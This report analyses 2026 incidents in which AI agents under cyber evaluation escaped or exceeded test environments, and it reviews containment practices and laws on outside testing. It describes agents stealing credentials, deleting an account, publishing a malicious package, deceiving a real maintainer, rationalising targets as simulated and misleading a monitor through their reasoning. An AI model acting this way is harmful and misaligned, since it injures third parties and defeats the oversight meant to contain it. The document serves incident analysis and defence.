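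AISI noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Risky Bulletin points out that using such a network was odd because the agents already had permission to use the internet. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines, much faster than OpenAI's responders had acted on 19 July. But AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself, and by then agents had been acting outside the scope for up to three days. AISI might have taken longer to notice an agent that used only its ordinary connection.

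The maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI blames its own task design for part of this. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. As in OpenAI's test, a task that seemed impossible may have encouraged agents to look outside that scope. But agents also took unauthorized actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed those instructions. It had judged the risk of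 open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

AISI stresses that the public cannot get these models in the configurations it tested. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5. Their version is therefore closer than the public one to what AISI tested. iTnews also reports that AISI searched around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

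### How the cases compare

| Case | Who ran the test | Internet access intended? | Controls that failed | Who noticed, and when | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | No | Network isolation; command for ending the task | Anthropic, at least six months later | Administrator access to a third party's system; one person's data read |
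| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | No | Network isolation; choice of fictional name | Anthropic, 24 July | Credentials and user data taken; an account deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | No | Network isolation | PyPI removed the package within an hour; Anthropic found the run on 24 July | Malicious package on 15 systems; one company's database entered |
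| Anthropic research model | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | No | Network isolation | Anthropic, 24 July | One company's systems entered |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | No | Network isolation | – | A real company hacked |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Yes | Limits on internet use; live monitoring | AISI, up to three days after the first action | None found |

The earliest of the three cases that Anthropic found on 24 July dates from April, so it went undetected for about three months. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular was watching these evaluations closely enough to notice the agents leaving the test environment. PyPI's checks caught the malicious package, but removing it did not alert Anthropic to where it had come from.

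AISI did much better on detection but worse on prevention. It knew that its agents could reach strangers and relied on the agents not to attack them. The lack of harm is weak evidence of how dangerous its set-up was, because the maintainer could have approved the code.

### The environment or the model?

Anthropic had some good reasons for thinking in July that the first three cases were mainly an operational failure. It had told the agents in their prompt that there was no internet access, and cyber ranges often include realistic details, so a real website was not obviously out of place. All three agents were pursuing their assigned task, and the newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real.

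Anthropic revised this view within weeks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it still blamed operational security, but also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In its full assessment, published on 9 September, Anthropic called these faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Biased reasoning means reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on.

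#### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed each tool result from the PyPI run, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the run, the agent clearly described only three results, about 1% of the total, that way.

This comparison exaggerates the bias because Anthropic asked the copies whether each result looked real, while the agent in the run commented only when it chose to. The agent had also read in its prompt that there was no internet, which was a reason to doubt realistic details.

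The prompt could not justify ignoring those details indefinitely, though. An agent might start out 99% sure that everything it sees is simulated. If each clue it then meets is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, five independent clues would raise the probability that the internet is real from 1% to about 71%. In practice the clues are not independent, because a good simulation would reproduce many realistic details at once, so a careful agent would look for something that a simulation could not easily fake. Anthropic found that in a run of almost 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

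Some of its arguments were also plainly bad. It took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that the environment was staged. When security scanners began installing its package, it treated them as a scripted part of the exercise.

#### Did its belief matter?

To test whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, Anthropic replayed the run from chosen points with different evidence about whether the internet was real. Shortly before the agent committed to the malicious package, clearer signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which it noted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, whether the evidence pointed to a real internet or a simulated one.

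Only an unambiguous statement that the host was real made a large difference. In replays where Anthropic inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the agent never continued with its original plan. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing instead.

Reminders of the scope wore off quickly. A reminder stopped the agent in 90% of replays when the agent had just read it, but in only 40% when the agent had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that an agent keeps doing something mainly because it is already doing it. This weakens, but does not refute, Anthropic's July suggestion that a clear statement of scope in the prompt would probably have kept the agents off the internet. These replays began after the agent had already gone out of scope, and an agent that knew its limits from the start might never have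 done so.

Järviniemi and colleagues, at AISI, ran a similar experiment on their own incident. They restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work, just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The agent continued the attack in every one of these replays, even with all 16 statements. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four statements were enough for it to usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

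Most of the other models that AISI tested this way, including two of OpenAI's, also attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

AISI also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the invalid arguments favoured continuing the attack, which Järviniemi and colleagues also take as a sign of bias. That point is less persuasive, because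 the maintainer was a real person, so invalid arguments were always more likely to support the false conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

Neither investigation shows that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. But the model admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise).

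#### Different faults in the other models

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When questioned at various points during its attack, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it always answered that nobody had. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced how often it acted against the target from about 69% to 23%, and a more forceful message from the operator reduced this to zero. A clear scope might therefore have prevented this attack, which partly supports Anthropic's original view.

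In July, Anthropic presented the research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. The model looks worse now, because when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 57% chance of continuing after 100 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued for much longer.

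Replays also suggest that this attack was avoidable. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, the model always ended it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit but could not. In both cases, a working way to quit might have prevented the intrusion, even with the internet connection open.

#### What training contributed

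Anthropic could not find a single cause of biased reasoning in its training, but it now considers it a mistake to have released the version of Mythos 5 that it chose. It had trained two versions. The first practised on exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, for example by rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The second was trained without these exercises and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which its staff found much more usable, although it had done slightly worse in alignment tests.

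In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and gave it more of these exercises. Its median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4 for the released model. The test used only 12 scenarios, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, the result is direct evidence that a training choice, and not only a fault in Irregular's network, made such behaviour more likely.

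Anthropic's newer models attacked less often in both organisations' later simulations, but the two disagree about why (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Anthropic thinks better training is probably responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer models were much more likely to recognise alignment tests, and may have behaved well for that reason. The drop in simulated attacks is therefore weak evidence that the same network fault would do less damage today.

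#### Weighing the two explanations

Isolation would have prevented all the cases in Irregular's environment, whatever was wrong with the models. Anthropic still believes this, and it is the strongest argument for the operational explanation. But that explanation does not account for AISI's results, in which five models with the same internet access as Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned actions, or for an agent that continued an attack after reading that its target was a real person.

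Operational failures and misalignment can also make each other worse. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the Mythos 5 transcript to see whether it would have raised an alarm. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A tester who relies on this kind of monitor could be misled by the same bad reasoning that led the agent to attack.

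Anthropic's change of mind carries some weight because it went against the company's interest. AISI's findings are less independent than they look, since AISI was investigating an incident in its own test and worked closely with Anthropic. Both organizations also relied heavily on AI models to classify the transcripts.

METR is the outside organisation best placed to check both accounts. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four cases. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but this was a separate and fairly light review based solely on Anthropic's August risk report, so it does not settle what caused the incidents. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. AISI, one of METR's funders, is also giving METR its transcripts for an independent review of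 AISI's own case.

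## How are evaluation environments now secured and tested?

Anthropic and AISI paused cyber tests after the July incidents and have since resumed most of them with new controls. OpenAI is rebuilding the infrastructure that its agents escaped from. The three organisations' new practices are mostly sensible and overlap a good deal. There is limited public evidence that these practices work, because the organisations that run the environments have done most of the testing themselves.

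### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published a set of practices and asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. It admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It said testers need stricter rules than ordinary customers because cyber tests run without classifiers and reward agents for persistence and for getting round obstacles, often over thousands of runs.

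Under the new practices, an agent should by default work in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only permitted connection is to the API that the harness uses to call the model, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The tester has to verify this configuration before every evaluation. Nobody had effectively verified the configuration of Irregular's environment, where Claude models got out through connections left open by mistake.

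Before a run, the tester should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. People supervise the attempt closely and instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, because an escape attempt in a wrongly connected environment could itself reach a stranger's computer.

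Anthropic recommends long trials, but even a long trial without an escape is fairly weak evidence that an environment is secure. After 500 failed attempts, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.6% per attempt. At that rate, an evaluation of 1,000 runs would almost certainly produce at least one escape if every agent tried as hard as in the trial. If only one agent in a hundred tried, the chance of an escape would be about 6%. Such trials are therefore better for finding faults to fix than for showing that none remain.

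Testers must also confirm that each task can be solved, since agents often look for another way when a target is offline or a task is impossible. Anthropic found related evidence when it trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment concerned flawed tasks in training, so it only indirectly supports checking tasks in a test.

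Such checks will miss some faults. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks and misconfigurations. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms.

The prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and phrase the boundaries as instructions. Anthropic's example is "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and gives the agent a reason to think that real websites are simulated.

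A monitor that has been given the exercise's scope should watch the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If the agent goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. In its own evaluations, Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks a suspected escape attempt before the command runs. The company uses a modified version in training, to avoid teaching models to evade the monitor.

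A monitor that ends a run whenever it flags an action has to raise very few false alarms. The run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package had almost 1,900 actions. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless actions, and the errors were independent, it would stop about 85% of well-behaved runs of that length. For 95% of them to finish, it could wrongly flag only about one in 37,000. A less accurate monitor would mostly cut off long runs, which testers need to see what an agent can do with enough time.

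Anthropic has resumed external tests under these practices and says it follows them internally, but it does not explain how it will check that testers comply. A tester who wants internet access must work out with Anthropic whether the tester can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope actions. This is reasonable, since people outside the test bear the risk, but it also gives Anthropic some control over how outsiders test its models.

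### What Australia, OpenAI and AISI add

Australia's ASD published its guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests and manage their risks. It covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. ASD advises organisations to start with threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse what it has been given.

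Two of its other recommendations are missing from Anthropic's list. Agents should have limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and operators should test their emergency shutdown procedures. The second recommendation addresses a problem OpenAI had in July, when it had no quick way to stop every run of a test.

ASD had already given related advice to organisations that use agents in their ordinary work. On 24 July, ASD (2026) recommended isolating agents, applying several overlapping controls and checking third-party tools before deployment. The package store in OpenAI's incident was a third-party tool.

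OpenAI has announced the most elaborate changes to its network. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that separate the agent from the underlying machine. One set of network controls surrounds the sandbox, and an independent set protects the larger cluster of computers. Technical controls block high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing shared services, and trying to prevent a compromised service from loosening its own network limits.

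As an exception, high-risk work may still use a cached internet service for specific purposes. In May, agents used OpenAI's existing web cache to create content on Hugging Face as well as to read from the internet, so a cache is safe only if it also limits what agents can send.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in what happens after an alarm. OpenAI aims to monitor the reasoning of every agent that has tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when on-call staff let a suspicious run continue. On 19 July, the first shutdown came five and a half hours after the alert. The new targets would reduce that delay to about an hour at most.

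Anthropic's classifier acts before anyone reviews the alarm, which gives an agent less time to do damage but interrupts more legitimate runs. That tradeoff seems right wherever an agent might reach outsiders. In a well-sealed environment, OpenAI's approach may be enough, particularly once the company finishes building a system that ends evaluations when nobody responds.

AISI promised three changes in its August incident report: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI has made all three with support from NCSC. AISI describes this as the first phase of the work and says it can now resume most of its evaluations.

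AISI staff must now justify giving an agent internet access. In its incident report, AISI said that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges.

AISI's rule for tasks is also stricter than Anthropic's, because it requires that the agent can solve the task by the intended route, not just that the task is solvable in principle. A task could pass Anthropic's check even if its only solution is out of scope. Some agents in AISI's July test believed they faced such a task.

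All four organisations want isolation and monitoring, and none considers a well-written prompt sufficient. AISI says that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

### Would these practices have prevented the incidents?

The ratings below are inferences from the published accounts of the 2026 incidents, not findings by the investigators. "Shortened" means the incident would probably still have begun but ended sooner.

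| Practice | Attack on Hugging Face | Claude models in Irregular's environment | AISI's test on the live internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside connection except to the model, verified before each run | Probably prevented, if applied to the package store | Very probably prevented | Prevented |
| Supervised escape attempts beforehand | Possibly prevented | Probably prevented | Unchanged |
| Checks that tasks are solvable | Possibly prevented | Mostly unchanged | Possibly prevented in some runs |
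| Scope written as instructions | Mostly unchanged | Probably prevented for Opus 4.7, uncertain for the others | Possibly prevented |
| Live monitor that can end a run | Shortened, possibly before the break-in | Shortened | Shortened |
| Limited, short-lived credentials | Mostly unchanged | Possibly prevented for Mythos 5 | Unchanged |
| Tested emergency shutdown | Shortened | Unchanged | Unchanged |

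Isolation works best because it doesn't depend on what the agent intends or whether anyone is watching. But how much it would have helped in OpenAI's case depends on how strictly the tester applied it. OpenAI's sandboxes already had no direct internet connection, so they would have passed a check for direct connections. Anthropic's rule allows only a connection to the model, so it would have excluded the package store too.

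Supervised escape attempts are rated only "possibly" for OpenAI because the agents used unreported flaws. A model told to look for a way out might have found these flaws in a trial, but it might have needed as much time and as many attempts as the agents had in the real evaluation. AISI's agents never left their sandbox, so a trial of the sandbox would not have helped in that case.

Checking tasks beforehand would have helped little in Irregular's environment, because in two of the four cases the target was available at the start and became unreachable during the run. A tester would have had to monitor the target as well as the agent, or give the agent a working way to end a broken task.

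The evidence that restricting credentials contains agents is also mixed. OpenAI's agents escaped again even after the company removed their shared login. But Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials from inside its exercise, so tighter limits on those credentials might have stopped it.

The rating for written scope is low in OpenAI's case because many agents joined the attack despite clear limits in the prompt. The instructions in the other two environments were less clear.

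A fast shutdown helps only after somebody notices a problem. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of its first alert, so more shutdown practice would have saved little time. But the harm in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for months. Live monitoring would have caught it sooner, but only if the monitor judged actions independently of the agent's own explanation, since Mythos 5's reasoning later misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

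### Has anyone independent tested a harness?

Outsiders have tested some of the controls around agents, but little is public about independent tests of a whole evaluation harness. Anthropic and OpenAI do not report such a test in their accounts of their new controls.

| Work | Who tested or reviewed | What it covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of Anthropic's recent internal evaluations | Anthropic | Escapes and misconfigurations | Finished, short summary published |
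| Attempts to escape Anthropic's virtual machines | Anthropic, using its own models | Isolation | Under way |
| Automated tests of OpenAI's research environments | OpenAI, using its own models | Isolation and configuration | First assessments under way, continuous testing planned |
| Tests of AISI's sandbox and research platform | AISI | Information leaks and misconfigurations | Published in April and July |
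| Attacks on AI companies' internal monitors | AISI; METR and Redwood Research | Monitoring of agents used inside the companies | Early findings published |
| Review of the Hugging Face attack | METR and Redwood Research | Agents' conduct, not safeguards | Published in August |
| Advice on the same attack | CrowdStrike, for OpenAI | Key findings and changes to security | No separate report |
| Reviews of the Anthropic and AISI incidents | METR | The incidents | Agreed |

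Developers' own tests have found real faults. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. The absence of breakouts is useful evidence but not conclusive, because Anthropic's first search for incidents in July had missed one.

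Developers that test their own security can also miss the weakest point. Anthropic had used its models to probe its own sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview, and by early summer it had finished much of a company-wide security programme that involved about 150 product engineers. It acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run in other organisations' environments. An outsider asked to map every place where Anthropic's unguarded models ran might have noticed the omission.

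AISI has published more about its own environment. In March it released SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark to test systematically whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Other organisations can use it to test agents against particular sandboxes, but they cannot tell from the results whether they have configured their own correctly.

In April, AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A sandbox can contain an agent and still leak information to it, which matters if that information helps the agent recognise a test or deceive staff.

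On 7 July, AISI published a case study on using frontier models to search the same platform for misconfigurations. Less than three weeks later, agents in one of its cyber tests began acting against third parties. AISI had deliberately given those agents internet access, and a search for misconfigurations will not necessarily catch a risk that comes from a deliberate decision. A thorough test of a harness therefore has to examine its design as well as its settings.

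Outside testing of AI companies' internal monitors comes closest to an independent test of evaluation environments. AISI's Control Red Team has attacked monitors at frontier AI companies and published early lessons in July. METR's staff did similar work at Anthropic and OpenAI. These monitors mostly watch agents doing a company's ordinary work, and an evaluation harness contains much more than monitors. But the projects show that a developer can let outsiders attack a sensitive control, and that the outsiders can publish general findings without giving attackers instructions.

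In their incident reviews, METR and Redwood Research did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's report does not describe CrowdStrike testing the completed changes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the repairs. OpenAI calls the committee's oversight independent. The committee may be independent of management, but it is part of the organisation's own board and so is not an outside tester.

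NCSC's part in AISI's repairs is more valuable technically because NCSC specialises in computer security. However, it belongs to the same government as AISI and helped make the changes it would be assessing. NCSC also helped review Zero Energy's architecture, but this did not prevent the router error there. The error let nothing out of the range, but it shows that reviewing a design is not the same as testing the system built from it.

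Publishing evaluation software helps a little, because anyone can inspect the code for flaws. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* has offered evaluators ready-made sandboxes since August 2025, and AISI released more of its evaluation software in June 2026. But outsiders would not have found Irregular's or AISI's fault by reading published code, because Irregular's was in a network connection and AISI's was in a decision about access.

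Shared standards are at an early stage. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to work with companies and other governments on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. OpenAI and Irregular are also preparing their joint paper on containment. Testers can assess a harness against such guidance, but certification would also require an independent assessor and an agreed standard for passing.

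Even a good certificate would go out of date quickly. OpenAI observes that security gaps often open by accident, sometimes through several unrelated changes over days or weeks. It concludes that organisations should keep attacking their own environments with AI agents to check that the most important protections still hold. Outside testers can't test that often, but they could test the harness before a major evaluation and after any large change, and check whether the developer's automated tests would have caught the faults they found.

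### Realism against containment

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to make its cyber ranges even more realistic. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI built its own ranges because public capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that defenders use.

The case for realistic test environments also rests on safety. An agent may fail in a sealed environment only because it lacks a program that any criminal could easily download. If the developer concludes that the model is incapable of the task, it may release the model with weak safeguards and put the public at risk. A dangerous ability that testers miss before release could affect far more people than an agent's stray action during a test.

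The people whom agents contact or attack during a test never agreed to take part. In AISI's July evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If AISI repeated the evaluation with a monitor that halted 90% of such runs before they did any harm, there would still be about a 63% chance that at least one got through, assuming the runs were independent. If the monitor halted 99%, the chance would be about 10%. Rates will differ for other models and tasks, but a large evaluation on the live internet needs a monitor that halts nearly all such runs.

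Recent results suggest that isolating a test environment hides less of an agent's ability than critics fear. Both Astra models took over Zero Energy without internet access. Most of the realism that Ghanem describes, such as varied operating systems, plausible network layouts and defensive software, is also possible in a closed network. Success in isolation is strong evidence of ability, but if an agent fails, testers can't tell whether it would have succeeded with internet access.

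A tester could run every task in isolation first, then consider internet access only for tasks where the transcripts show that the agent failed because it lacked a tool or piece of information. Most runs would then pose no risk to outsiders. This would take longer, which is a problem for testers who have a model for only a few days.

When an agent needs something from outside, AISI favours fine-grained network controls that preserve some realism. These controls reduce the risk, but a permitted website can still be dangerous if other people use it. AISI's agents could find useful software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but they also targeted the maintainer there. An agent allowed to read a site should therefore not automatically be allowed to post on it.

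Another compromise is to bring the tools to the agent. OpenAI's package store did this but was itself connected to the internet. A tester could instead fill a store in advance, then disconnect it. The agent might still lack an unusual program, but the tester could add it and repeat the run.

Some behaviour, such as deceiving the maintainers of a software project, cannot acceptably be tested on the real internet without the consent of the people involved. Simulation is the better choice in these cases, even though agents sometimes notice that they are in one. AISI used simulation in its later tests of GPT-6 Astra.

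Testers should isolate evaluation environments by default because they can partly make up for the lost realism with better cyber ranges, more time and repeated runs, but they cannot undo an attack on a third party. They should publish which tasks they dropped and which tools were missing, so that developers don't assume the agent lacks abilities that the environment kept it from using.

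## What obliges developers to admit outside testers, and what follows from the findings?

As of December 2026, most outside testing of unreleased models happens because developers agree to it. The European Union comes closest to requiring it. Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of the laws requires developers to let outsiders test unreleased models. Testing by the US and UK governments depends on arrangements that developers can leave.

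### What the rules require

| Rule | Who it covers | Outside testing | Timing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models who sign the code | Required, with two exceptions | Before the model goes on the EU market | Under the Act as adopted, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Not required, but large developers must disclose whether it took place | Before deployment, since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
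| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Not required | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | A yearly compliance audit, but no test of the model | From 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| CAISI agreements | Five developers | Voluntary | Before deployment | None |
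| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers who choose to take part | Voluntary | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None |
| UK access for AISI | Developers who choose to take part | Voluntary | No fixed period | None |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and limit systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model among these risks. Signing the code is optional, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

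A signatory must bring in qualified independent evaluators, in addition to running its own tests, before it puts a model on the market. It must give them adequate access, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their express permission. This restriction makes it harder to train a model against their tests.

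A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process or that predates the code. The new model's benchmark scores must also be no higher, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. GPT-6 Astra should not qualify, because it did far better than its predecessor in cyber tests. The second case is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Because good testers are scarce, the second exception could become the more important one.

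According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the Commission's AI Office could enforce these rules on new models from August 2026 and on older ones from August 2027.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside testers can therefore comply by saying so. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can satisfy these duties. A July 2025 analysis by a California State Assembly committee describes an earlier draft that would have required yearly third-party audits, starting only in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

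New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and gave the state's Department of Financial Services power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois went furthest by adding an audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a first, with no counterpart in California or New York. But the auditor checks compliance, and a company can comply fully without any outsider having tested its model's security.

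At the federal level, CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has pre-deployment agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of cyber ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

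Trump's AI executive order provides for up to 30 days of government access before a model is released to partners, which may happen before its public release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) instead describes this as 30 days of access before public release. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days, but industry complaints about overregulation delayed the signing. The final order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

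The public can't tell what the framework adds to the order. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The White House still had not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to AISI because the White House had asked developers not to share new models with the institute until the US had reviewed them. The administration has since declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

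AISI has no legal right to see a model before release. Anthropic could therefore launch Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI first, and the UK minister's assurance that AISI would keep its early access depends on developers continuing to cooperate.

### When does "before deployment" begin?

The rules use different events as their starting point. The EU code uses the date a model goes on the market, and the US order uses the model's release to trusted partners. Under California's SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models*, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving selected customers a preview therefore counts as deployment, but giving the model to METR for testing does not.

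A company can use a model internally for months before any of these dates. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the first warning signs appeared while the model was still in training. None of the rules in the table would have required an outsider to examine it before the attack.

Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A duty to test models before release would not apply to a model that was never released, however capable it was.

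Some duties begin earlier. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a large developer's safety framework in California must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the developer must report its assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the developer writes those assessments itself. The EU code requires "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life at trigger points, such as when the model reaches a certain stage of development or gains access to new tools. These evaluations don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment, including the rule on outside evaluators.

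Earlier outside testing is feasible, since METR has tested models that four companies were using internally, although all four volunteered. A sensible trigger would be when a model first gets tools and a network connection inside the company, because it can then damage other people's systems. The EU could do this by applying its rule on outside evaluators to one of the code's existing trigger points. But testers already have too little time, and they would spend some of it on models that never reach the public.

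### Who has to hear about an incident?

When an agent leaves its test environment, the developer may have to notify a government, warn the people affected, or both. The new AI laws deal mainly with notifying governments.

Signatories to the EU code report serious incidents to the AI Office. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. New York will require developers to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of identifying it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the act before its final amendment. California generally allows 15 days.

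Developers may not have to report many test incidents under California's SB 53. The law covers thefts of model weights and losses of control that cause death or injury, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to report that its models stole data and deleted an account from inside Irregular's environment. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because the agents also disguised some of their actions.

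Even when an incident qualifies, the deadline may do little to speed up the warning, because most of the delay in the 2026 cases came before the responsible organisation knew what had happened.

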